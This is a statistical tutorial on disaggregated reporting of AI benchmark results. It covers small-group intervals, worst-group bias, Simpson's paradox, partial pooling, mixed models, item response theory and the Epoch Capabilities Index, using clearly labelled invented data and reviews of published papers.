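*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023), a policy article in *Science*, argues that overall scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. Its main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another example, an AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall scores might replace its radiologists, but the missed cancers are a reason to use both.

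Their other complaint is that outsiders can't do the breakdowns themselves, because researchers seldom publish item-level results. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. That analysis dates from 2018, so it says little about current practice. The article ends up with four guidelines:

1. Report performance separately for features that researchers expect, or have shown, to affect it, and explain any decision to combine scores.
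2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with its features.
3. Publish every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. Publish the items' details too, including the correct answers and all the feature labels.

Burnell and colleagues concede that breaking results down has drawbacks. Labelling items takes a lot of work, choosing the features takes expertise, and breakdowns take up space in a paper, though they can go in online supplements. Privacy concerns sometimes rule out releasing item-level results. They also warn that analysing small subsets of the data can produce spurious findings. To guard against this, they suggest using larger and more varied benchmarks, correcting for multiple comparisons, and naming the important features beforehand.

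There is a very strong case for publishing item-level results, since this takes developers little effort and lets anyone check a claim. The case for printing many breakdowns is weaker than the article suggests, because the slices are usually small. If a benchmark is cut into four equal parts, each part's score has twice the standard error of the overall score.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups, in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), asked for results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics when AI is used in areas such as housing and lending. Most benchmark items aren't associated with a race or sex, so evaluators often have to create the comparison themselves. One way is to send the model the same housing request several times, changing only the details that indicate who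 is asking, and then analyse the paired differences.

### Choosing what to break down

The safest features are the ones an evaluator chooses before seeing any results. An evaluator who runs independent tests on 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) say that researchers who replace survey respondents with language models should fix both the subgroups and the largest acceptable error in advance.

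A feature should describe the item or the user, and shouldn't depend on the answers of the systems being compared. People most often make this mistake when they group items by difficulty. Suppose an analyst defines the hard items in the invented data as the 50 that A got wrong. B solves 24 of them, or 48%, while A scores zero by definition. If the hard items are instead the 38 that B got wrong, A solves 12 and B scores zero. Defining difficulty by human experts' ratings or other systems' results avoids this circularity. Grouping by answer length causes a similar problem, since each system then has different items in the "long answer" group.

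Labels contain errors, which make groups look more alike than they are. If two groups are the same size and 10% of the items in each have the other group's label, a true difference of 20 points will appear as 16. Evaluators should therefore have two people label a sample of items independently and publish how often they agree. This check matters at least as much when a language model does the labelling.

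Each group also needs enough items for its score to be worth reporting. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% interval reaches about 18 points either side of the score with 25 items, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. If an evaluator splits a benchmark into two equal halves, the difference between B's leads in the two halves has twice the standard error of B's overall lead, so detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many items as detecting an overall lead of that size. If 18% of items are discordant, detecting a three-point difference between the halves takes more than 6,000 items.

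Analysts can also look for patterns that nobody predicted. Burnell and colleagues recommend using regression and machine learning to find features that predict failure. Analysts should label such findings as exploratory and test them either on new items or on half of the original items, set aside at the start.

### What four languages can support

| Language | Items | A, 95% interval | B, 95% interval | B's lead (standard error) | Mid-p |
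|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 72 to 86 | 83 to 94 | +10 (3.4) | 0.004 |
| Spanish | 50 | 58 to 83 | 69 to 90 | +10 (5.8) | 0.11 |
| Swahili | 20 | 43 to 82 | 30 to 70 | −15 (10.7) | 0.22 |
| Yoruba | 10 | 24 to 76 | 11 to 60 | −20 (19.0) | 0.38 |

*Invented data: Wilson intervals in percent, leads in percentage points, and McNemar mid-p values.*

We learn almost nothing about either system from ten Yoruba items, since both intervals are about 50 points wide. An evaluator shouldn't claim that A is better at Yoruba, but should still publish the counts, which others may be able to combine with other data.

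B leads by exactly 10 points in both English and Spanish, but the last column shows that only the English lead is significant, because English has more items. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another is therefore not evidence that the groups differ. Two groups can also differ significantly when neither result is significant by itself. This is the case for Spanish and Swahili, where B's leads are 25 points apart (p = 0.04).

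The right method tests the difference between the leads directly. English and Swahili contain separate items, so the variances add up:

SE = √(3.42² + 10.67²) = 11.2 points

B leads A by 10 points in English and trails by 15 in Swahili. The 25-point difference between the two languages is 2.23 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.026. This p-value is approximate because A and B differ on only five Swahili items. But four languages make six pairs, and nobody chose this pair in advance, so a Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by six, to about 0.15. A single test of whether B's lead is the same in all four languages gives a p-value of about 0.06. There is some evidence that B's lead depends on the language, but not enough to establish it.

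A planned comparison could have done better. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) used *IrokoBench*, a set of three tests in 17 African languages, and found the lowest scores in languages with the least text on the web. An evaluator who knew this could have decided beforehand to compare B's lead in English and Spanish with its lead in Swahili and Yoruba. B leads by 10 points in the first pair and trails by 16.7 in the second. The difference of 26.7 points has a standard error of 10.0 and a p-value of about 0.008, which needs no correction because there is only one test. An analyst who chose this grouping after seeing the table could not validly claim the same p-value.

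When the groups contain matching items, such as translations of the same questions, the analyst can pair items across groups, which usually makes the estimated difference between them more precise.

### The worst group usually looks worse than it is

Many safety and fairness claims are about the group with the lowest score, and that score is biased downwards for the same reason as a worst-task score. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 75% in each of ten groups, and each group has 20 items. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 60% and the highest about 89%, so a report would typically show a gap of about 29 points between the best and worst groups, even though the system is equally accurate on all of them. With 200 items per group, the lowest score would still average about 70%.

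*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six common summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. In simulations, all six exaggerated the true differences. The exaggeration grew when the same number of people was divided into more and smaller groups, so a breakdown into 40 languages can look less fair than one into 15 age bands even if the true differences are equally large.

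For one summary, the variance of the group scores, there is a simple correction:

true variance between groups ≈ variance of the group scores − average squared standard error

A's four language scores have a variance of 162 squared points, and we would expect about 104 of that from sampling noise. Subtracting the noise leaves 58, which reduces the standard deviation from 12.7 points to 7.6. B's scores have a variance of 783, and subtracting 93 for noise leaves 690, or a standard deviation of 26.3 points. Real differences between languages therefore seem to account for nearly 90% of the variance in B's scores but only about a third of the variance in A's. Four languages are too few to estimate either standard deviation well.

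An ordinary bootstrap interval around such a summary doesn't solve the problem. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with identical true accuracy, and the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value of zero. Applying the correction to each resample didn't help either, because the original scores already contain sampling noise and resampling adds a second layer of about the same size. Subtracting both raised coverage to more than 99%, and to between 93% and 95% in simulations where the groups truly differed.

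The correction changed the conclusion on a real data set too. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in US census data earned more than $50,000, then measured the share of high earners it found in each race and age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between groups, but the corrected ones included zero.

An evaluator who wants to report the worst group can use half the items to find it and the other half to score it. The score from the second half is an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, but by chance that group may not be the worst one. Someone who cares about a particular group should name it in advance, which removes the problem.

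### When every group points the other way

*Simpson's paradox* occurs when one system does better in every group but worse overall. Here are two more invented systems, scored on live requests from different customers.

| System | English | Swahili | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
| F | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

*Invented data: requests handled correctly.*

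E is better in both languages but scores 15 points lower overall, because four in five of its requests were in Swahili, which is harder for both systems. The usual remedy is to reweight both systems' results to the same mix. If each had received half its requests in each language, E would score 77.5% and F 70%. Burnell and colleagues make the related point that the face classifier's accuracy would be much higher on a test that contained only light-skinned faces.

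The paradox needs a different mix of items for each system, so it can't arise when both answer the same items and every item counts. B's overall lead over A is then a weighted average of its leads in the four languages:

0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.10 × (−15) + 0.05 × (−20) = 6 points

B wins overall despite losing in Swahili and Yoruba because of how the four leads are weighted. If all four were negative, their weighted average would be negative too.

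An evaluator who leaves out refusals or unfinished runs can end up scoring systems on different mixes of questions without noticing, because one system may lose mostly hard questions. A quick way to detect this is to check that every system has the same number of scored items in each group.

### Borrowing information for very small groups

Breaking results down by several features at once quickly produces tiny groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give an example with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women aged 80 or over, but only six were Hispanic women in that age group. Race, age and sex together made 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people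 the breakdown is meant to protect.

Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate each group's score partly from related groups. Their regression predicts the score from a general average, an effect for each race, age band and sex, and an adjustment for each of the 32 combinations. It can also include background facts such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The method, called lasso regression, picks the effects that minimise

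Σ (score − prediction)² / SE² + λ × Σ |effect|

where the first sum runs over groups and the second over effects. Dividing by the squared standard error gives less weight to small groups, whose scores are noisy. The second part penalises large effects and sets many to zero. With λ = 0 the regression simply reproduces the raw scores, while a very large λ gives every group the same average. The researchers chose λ by *cross-validation*, which means fitting the regression on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

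The method was tested on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from about 74,000 hospital admissions, and the estimates were compared with the results for the full set. They were much more accurate than raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still covered the true values about as often as they should. Two older and simpler methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, pull every group's score towards the average. They did about as well, so most of the benefit comes from pulling the scores together and not from this particular regression. Unlike them, the regression comes with confidence intervals and can include background facts. The intervals need a special method because the estimates are deliberately biased towards related groups.

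The same framework can test whether a combination of features has an effect beyond the features' separate effects. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. The systems made the most errors with Black men. An analysis that treated all the recordings as independent found evidence that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones (p < 0.001). An analysis that first averaged each speaker's recordings found evidence only for the separate effects. The second analysis is the right one for claims about people, because recordings of the same person are not independent. A breakdown by type of user therefore needs many users, even if each one sends many requests.

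The tests found no variation between groups for some measures in the hospital data, including the share of readmitted patients that the model missed. Herlihy and colleagues rightly attribute this to small samples and don't present it as evidence of equal treatment. Neither of their applications involved a language model, so an evaluator should check the method on benchmark data before relying on it for very small groups.

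### Are 300 items per language enough?

A standard minimum size would help evaluators plan a breakdown. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, recommend at least 300 items and treat results from fewer as very noisy. They used AfriXNLI, the part of IrokoBench in which a system must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested two small models in 16 languages on random subsets of 50 to 500 items, repeating the draws several times. As the subsets grew, the spread in scores between them fell sharply at first and levelled off at around 300 items. Under a stricter criterion, which allowed the average score to move by no more than half a point as the subset grew, the number of items needed ranged from 200 to more than 500, depending on the language.

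This design makes scores look more stable than they are. Adelani and colleagues report that AfriXNLI has only 600 test items per language, so any two subsets of 500 share at least 400 items. The expected spread of scores across subsets of m items is the ordinary standard error multiplied by √(1 − m/600), which falls to zero when the subset contains all 600. The ordinary standard error, which matters for estimating accuracy beyond these 600 items, does not fall to zero when all of them are used.

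| Items in the subset | Expected spread between subsets | Ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 0 | 1.9 |

*Calculated for a true accuracy of one third, in percentage points.*

The paper also claims that small test sets systematically overestimate performance, but random subsets have the same expected accuracy whatever their size. One model's Yoruba score fell from 35.3% with 50 items to 28.9% with 500, but averages over a few draws of 50 items can easily be off by several points. Similar declines in other languages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the items are translations of the same sentences. If the researchers used the same draws for every language, one draw of easy sentences would have raised many scores at once.

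A bigger problem is that most of the published scores are close to or below the 33% or so that guessing would get, since the three answers are equally common in AfriXNLI. One model scored 24.9% on 500 Shona items, about four standard errors worse than guessing, which suggests an error such as mismatched answer labels. Adelani and colleagues' best fine-tuned model, which is about the same size, averaged 65.7% across the African languages. We therefore can't tell from Tiwari and colleagues' results how many items a working model needs in each language, and the differences they found between languages may be mostly noise.

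By the ordinary formulas, a 95% interval from 300 items extends 5 to 6 points either side of the score when accuracy is between about 30% and 75%. That is precise enough for a rough description of one system in one language. If two systems differ on 18% of items, a comparison with 300 items per language has 80% power only for gaps of about 7 points or more. Detecting that one system's lead is larger in one language than in another requires the leads to differ by about 10 points, or somewhat less if the analyst pairs translated items. Even with all 600 AfriXNLI items, an analyst can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more between two such systems in one language.

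## Estimating ability, difficulty and group effects with one regression

Ten Yoruba items can't support much of a conclusion by themselves, but they are part of a table of results for two systems on 200 items. A single regression on the whole table can estimate how able each system is, how hard the items are and how much the language matters. It can also use data from larger groups to improve the estimate for a small one, which makes estimates more accurate on average but can hide the gap an evaluator is looking for.

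### Ability minus difficulty

An analyst can't simply add effects to a percentage, because a strong system on an easy item could end up above 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.10, and they have no upper or lower limit. The basic model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

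The system's chance of success is 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units higher and 95% at three.

Two scores per item are too few to estimate each item's difficulty well, so the analyst treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates their spread. A regression that combines such random effects with ordinary ones, like the two abilities here, is a *mixed model*. The version for right-or-wrong scores is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

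If we set the average difficulty to zero, the best fit to the invented data gives A an ability of 2.29 and B an ability of 2.98, and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.9. B's advantage of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 24/12, the number of items only B solved divided by the number only A solved. When only one system solves an item, the item's difficulty cancels out, and the odds that B was the one that solved it depend only on the difference in ability. The regression therefore compares A and B on the same 36 discordant items as McNemar's test, and the p-value is again about 0.05.

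To include languages, the analyst adds two terms:

log-odds = ability − difficulty + language effect + system-by-language effect

The language effect makes Yoruba harder or easier for both systems. The last term allows B to do badly in Swahili while A does adequately. Without it, the model assumes that B has the same advantage in log-odds in every language, however much data it is fitted to.

Leads that are equal in percentage points can also differ in log-odds. B leads by 10 points in both English and Spanish, but its lead in log-odds is log(15/3) = 1.61 in English and log(7/2) = 1.25 in Spanish. An analyst who finds that a lead in log-odds varies between groups should check whether it also varies in percentage points, which most readers care about.

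### Turning ability back into accuracy

A's ability of 2.29 gives it a 91% chance on an item of average difficulty, yet A scored 75%. The two figures differ because A is already near the top on an average item, so an easier item can add only a few points while a harder one can take away dozens. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst must average over the whole range of difficulties:

1. draw a large number of difficulties from the fitted distribution;
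2. calculate the system's chance of success at each one;
3. take the average.

This correctly gives 75% for A and 81% for B. Skipping the averaging would give 91% and 95%, and shrink B's lead from six points to four. To get an interval, the analyst repeats the steps with many plausible values of the abilities and the spread.

### Item response theory

Educational testers use the same idea, called *item response theory*, to compare students who sat different exams. The basic model above, with one difficulty per item, is the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* attributes the model's special status partly to the "sufficiency of sum scores", meaning that a system's number of right answers contains all the information in the data about its ability. If every system answers the same items once, ranking them by Rasch ability therefore gives the same order as ranking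 them by accuracy. The model is more useful when systems have answered different items, because it can adjust for differences in item difficulty, provided that enough items or systems overlap to link the sets.

Two common extensions give each item more parameters. The first multiplies (ability − difficulty) by a slope, which is larger for items that separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply. Items with larger slopes count for more in the ability estimates, so the ranking of systems can differ from their ranking by accuracy. The second adds a floor for guessing, so that a system with very low ability still has a 25% chance on a four-option question. Both need results from many systems, because an item's slope can be estimated only from how different systems do on it.

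### What the NIST models found

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to simulated data and to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond they compared three ways of estimating generalized accuracy. All three gave similar estimates, but the intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower when several trials per item were averaged, and narrowest for the mixed model.

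The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, and NIST claims it only for well-specified statistical models. If the item difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the interval may be narrow and wrong. An evaluator who can run several trials per item gets part of the extra precision without that risk.

The regression models also estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels predicted little. Questions labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had almost the same median difficulty, and the undergraduate ones varied the most. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Testing people on the same questions would help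 decide between these explanations. Either way, splitting GPQA-Diamond results by the writers' labels is a poor way to measure how well a system does on harder questions.

Mixed models also separate the variance between items from the variance within them. NIST used this to find that, of the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks with averages near 83%, the one about tables had more variance between questions and less within them. The second finding nearly follows from the first, because right-or-wrong scores with an average of 83% always have a total variance of about 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14. The difference between the tasks still matters to users, who can learn which table questions a system fails and avoid them, but can't do so if failures are scattered at random.

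### Partial pooling, worked by hand

An analyst who wants a score for Yoruba could use only the ten Yoruba items, or could assume that Yoruba is like everything else and use the overall score. *Partial pooling* is a weighted average of the two. In a mixed model the data determine the weights, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a fixed prior. Suppose that each system starts with 20 imaginary items in every language, answered at its overall success rate:

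pooled score = (right answers + 20 × overall score) / (items + 20)

For A in Yoruba this is (5 + 15)/30, or 67%. For B it is (3 + 16.2)/30, or 64%.

| Language | Items | A, raw | A, pooled | B, raw | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 80 | 79 | 90 | 89 |
| Spanish | 50 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 82 |
| Swahili | 20 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 66 |
| Yoruba | 10 | 50 | 67 | 30 | 64 |

*Invented data: scores in percent, with a prior worth 20 items at each system's overall score.*

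The English and Spanish scores hardly change, because 120 or 50 real items outweigh 20 imaginary ones. In Yoruba, the imaginary items have two thirds of the weight, so A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 2.7. With 100 Yoruba items and the same raw scores, A would keep most of its lead, with pooled scores of 54% to 38%.

Pooling is reasonable when someone needs estimates for many small groups, but the hospital data of Herlihy and colleagues support it only for groups on average. If B really is bad at Yoruba, a Yoruba speaker is badly misled by the 64% estimate, which comes from an overall score based mostly on English. Small groups are also the most likely to be neglected in training, so pooling tends to hide failures where they are most probable.

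An evaluator should at least show the raw and pooled scores side by side, with the number of items. A reader who sees 3 out of 10 next to 64% will know that the pooled score is based mostly on an assumption.

A better prior can reduce the problem by pulling Yoruba towards languages that resemble it, rather than towards the overall score. The model can do this with a *group-level predictor*, such as the amount of text in each language on the web. If the 20 imaginary items had each system's success rate in Swahili, the pooled Yoruba scores would be 60% for A and 43% for B, and most of the gap would remain.

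The evaluator should also check whether the data are plausible under the prior. Under the 20-item prior, B's true accuracy in a language is probably within about 17 points of 81%, and B would get three or fewer of ten items right only about 0.5% of the time. The corresponding probability for A's result, five or fewer, is 12%. The prior is therefore believable for A but not for B, and the 64% estimate for B should not be published.

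Estimating the strength of the prior from the data still leaves the pooled Yoruba scores uncertain here. After the previous section's correction for noise, A's scores varied little between languages and B's varied a lot. This implies a prior worth about 31 items for A and only one for B, which gives pooled Yoruba scores of 69% and 35%. A now leads by 34 points, more than in the raw data. With only four languages, a wide range of pooled scores is defensible, and the only real solution is to test more Yoruba items.

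### HiBayES and its comparison with t-tests

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The package fits Bayesian mixed models with several levels, in which items belong to subdomains, such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains belong to domains, such as coding. At each level, the model pulls the estimates within a group towards the group's average. It produces a probability distribution for every quantity it estimates, which helps with safety thresholds. If a developer must act once a system passes 25% on some test, the probability that its true rate exceeds 25% is more informative than whether it scored 24.9% or 25.1%.

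The package is advertised as strong on small samples, with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but the paper's first two examples are much larger. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The Bayesian model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues warn that the conventional error bars were much narrower, but those bars show only one standard error. The conventional 95% intervals are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost identical to the Bayesian ones.

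They also argue that a t-test would require padding or discarding data, because the two domains have different numbers of items. This is true of a paired t-test, but pairing makes no sense for two separate sets of items, and an unpaired t-test allows sets of different sizes.

The second example compares the same system with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The t-tests showed significant differences on DS-1000 (coding) and BoolQ (reading), and HiBayES showed similar ones. Luettgau and colleagues see an advantage in their intervals also showing the size of each difference, but ordinary confidence intervals do this too.

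In the third and most useful example, four systems attempted 165 tasks from GAIA about ten times each, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The paper uses this as its case with few data points, but the data are sparse only within each task, as there were 11,650 attempts in total. For most tasks, systems either always succeeded or always failed. A *beta-binomial* model handles this by giving each combination of system, task and effort its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can cluster near 0% and 100%. It fitted better than an ordinary binomial model without these separate rates. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

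Luettgau and colleagues also argue that effort matters by showing that the beta-binomial model outperforms a model without effort. But that model was binomial, so the two differed in more than effort, and the estimated effects are better evidence that effort matters. The advice to use beta-binomial models for agent tasks seems sound, because an ordinary binomial model would overstate how much information ten near-identical attempts provide.

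Some of the priors deserve more caution than the paper's phrase "mildly informative" suggests. In the first example, the prior puts a 95% probability on the standard deviation between domains being below about 0.2 in log-odds, but the two estimated accuracies are about 1.8 apart on that scale. Thousands of items easily outweigh the prior, but ten might not. For a system near 75% accuracy, a spread of 0.2 pools as strongly as about 130 imaginary items, far more than the 20 that concealed B's weakness in Yoruba. Anyone using HiBayES on small samples should choose wider priors and run the check described above. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting the model.

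The paper's rule for declaring two systems equivalent is also unsafe. It requires only that one system's interval lie entirely inside the other's. If one system gets 5 of 10 items right and another gets 60 of 100, their intervals are roughly 24% to 76% and 50% to 69%. The rule would call them equivalent, even though we know very little about the first system. A Bayesian analyst can instead calculate the probability that the difference between their accuracies lies within a margin fixed in advance.

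The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a web summary of the paper, adds that the method can compare many systems without statistical adjustments. Partial pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme scores towards the average, but it doesn't guarantee a family-wise error rate of 5%, and its effect depends on the priors. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are stronger evidence for using such models on small samples than the HiBayES examples are.

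### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses it to compare systems released years apart, which may share no unsaturated benchmark. The index combines 41 benchmarks and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, estimates their relative difficulty from systems tested on several of them. If the same systems score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and a newer system's score on it can be placed on the same scale.

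The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how sharply expected scores rise with ability. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a system's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates systems well when their ECI is near its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range. To be included, a system needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after normalization, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability.

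The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the model fits all the data jointly, Epoch AI notes that a system's value may shift slightly when other results come in, even if its own scores haven't changed. Suppose the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 on its internal scale, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer system at 3. The newer system's ECI is 130 + 20 × 3/2 = 160. If extra benchmark results raise GPT-5 to 2.2 and the other two values stay the same, the newer system's ECI falls to 157.3. ECI values from different editions therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same chart, just like index scores from different versions.

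The two anchors have no intervals because their scores are fixed, and other systems' intervals tend to widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's results, GPT-5.1 has a 90% interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That wider interval extends almost three months of progress in each direction, at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and easily includes Claude Opus 5's score of 161.6. A one-point lead near the top is therefore weak evidence that one system is more capable than another. The right test uses an interval for the difference between the two scores, because systems measured against the same anchors share some of their error.

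A single scale also assumes that systems differ mainly in one general ability. A specialised system can be excellent in its field and still get a low ECI, and a system tuned to well-known benchmarks can get an ECI that is too high. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help with specialised systems but not with benchmark tuning.

Claims about steady progress also depend on the formula. The ECI of the best systems has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, but the line is straight only because the logistic curve defines what counts as an equal step. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the systems differently, while leaving their order much the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, aims to detect sudden accelerations in progress, and a finding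 of acceleration would be more convincing if it held under several curves. In a post about the paper with the same title, Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" and asks for better methods of detecting acceleration.

### Checking the model

Bayesian software explores the plausible values with several separate runs, called chains, which should reach similar results. A statistic called R-hat measures how closely the chains match and should be close to 1. Epoch AI requires an R-hat of at most 1.01, the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws for every quantity, and no *divergences*, which are warnings that the software has failed to explore part of the range. These checks test only whether the calculation worked, so a badly chosen model can pass them all.

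To check whether the model fits the data, the analyst uses it to simulate new tables of results and compares them with the real one. The basic model reproduces both scores and all the wins and losses in the invented data. But it also implies that about half of A's variance per item comes from inconsistency, whereas the true share in the earlier example with repeated trials was 32%. The model overestimates inconsistency because it has only one difficulty per item, shared by both systems, so it treats items that suit A but not B as luck. Adding an effect for each combination of system and item would fix this, but it requires several trials per item.

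Other signs of a poor fit are easy to check for. If many more items have 0% or 100% success than the simulations produce, a beta-binomial model may fit better. If strong systems fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. When a large group's fitted score is far from its raw score, the prior is too strong or an important effect is missing. If errors are correlated within a passage or a software project, the regression needs a cluster effect. When there are still several candidate regressions, cross-validation shows which one best predicts held-out results. Luettgau and colleagues use WAIC, a faster approximation to cross-validation.

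### When a plain mean is better

A mixed model is worth using when systems have answered different items, when there are many small groups, or when the evaluator wants to know which items are hard. It adds almost nothing to a comparison of A and B on 200 shared items, as the p-value of 0.05 showed. The plain mean requires no assumption about how item difficulties are distributed, anyone can recompute it, and with a proper standard error it gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy.

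The mean is also safer for benchmark accuracy, for metrics with a direct practical meaning such as the share of refunds handled correctly, and for any public claim about one named group with a decent number of items. If a mixed model and a plain mean lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should report both and find out which assumption causes the difference, as the 20 imaginary items did for Yoruba.

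## Predicting success on items that were not tested

A mixed model can estimate how hard each of the 200 invented items was, but it has no estimate for item 201. To predict a score on a new item, an analyst needs facts about it that are known before any system is tested on it, such as its language, topic or length. A *prediction model*, which researchers often call an assessor, uses those facts to estimate the probability of success. The analyst trains it on a system's scores on other items.

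A prediction model can use the same formula as a regression that explains results, but analysts judge it by how small its errors are on items that were not used to fit it. They judge an explanatory regression by whether its coefficients are credible, for example whether asking a question in Swahili really lowers the chance of success by the stated amount. The features in a prediction model don't have to be causes. If long questions happen to come from a harder source, length will predict failure well, at least until someone writes long questions that are easy.

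### Building and checking a prediction model

The usual steps are to

1. choose features that are known before the system answers, so the length of the question is allowed but the length of the answer isn't;
2. split the items into parts for training, calibration and testing, and keep each cluster in one part so that the test doesn't consist of near-copies of the training items;
3. fit the model, which may be a logistic regression or something more flexible, such as a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees;
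4. check the calibration, meaning that the system should solve about 80% of the items with predictions near 80%, and use the calibration part to correct any mismatch;
5. measure the errors on the test part, and compare them with those of a simple baseline;
6. repeat the exercise with whole kinds of task left out of the training data.

Two measures from the Princeton reliability study also work for prediction models. The *Brier score* is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The Princeton team subtracted this average from 1, but this section does not, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for every item gives 0.25. The *AUC* (area under the curve), which that study called discrimination, is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success got the higher predicted probability, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5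 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An evaluator should report both calibration and AUC. Halving every predicted probability leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the predictions far too pessimistic. Predicting a system's average for every item gives good calibration as long as new items resemble the old ones, but the AUC is 0.5 because easy and hard items get the same prediction.

### A breakdown is the simplest prediction model

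Expecting A to score 80% in English and 50% in Yoruba next time, because it did so before, amounts to using a prediction model with one feature, the item's language. On the invented data, predicting a 75% chance of success for A on every item gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and predicting A's score in the item's language gives 0.1817. But those language scores were calculated from the same items they are used to predict. A fairer check, *leave-one-out* cross-validation, predicts the result on each item from all the others.

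| Prediction for each item | A, same data | A, leave-one-out | B, same data | B, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.1875 | 0.1894 | 0.1539 | 0.1555 |
| Score in the item's language | 0.1817 | 0.1907 | 0.1264 | 0.1340 |

*Invented data: Brier scores.*

A's small gain disappears because the errors in the Swahili and Yoruba scores worsen the predictions more than the breakdown improves them. B keeps most of its gain. This fits the earlier estimate that real differences between languages explain most of the variation in B's language scores but only about a third of it in A's. Even for B, language is a modest predictor, with an AUC of 0.73 on the same data.

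### Scoring items by what they demand

Better features should give better predictions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands of an item. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge, with levels roughly from elementary school to graduate study. The other two rate how unusual the item is and how much work it contains. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a 19th feature records how hard the answer is to guess.

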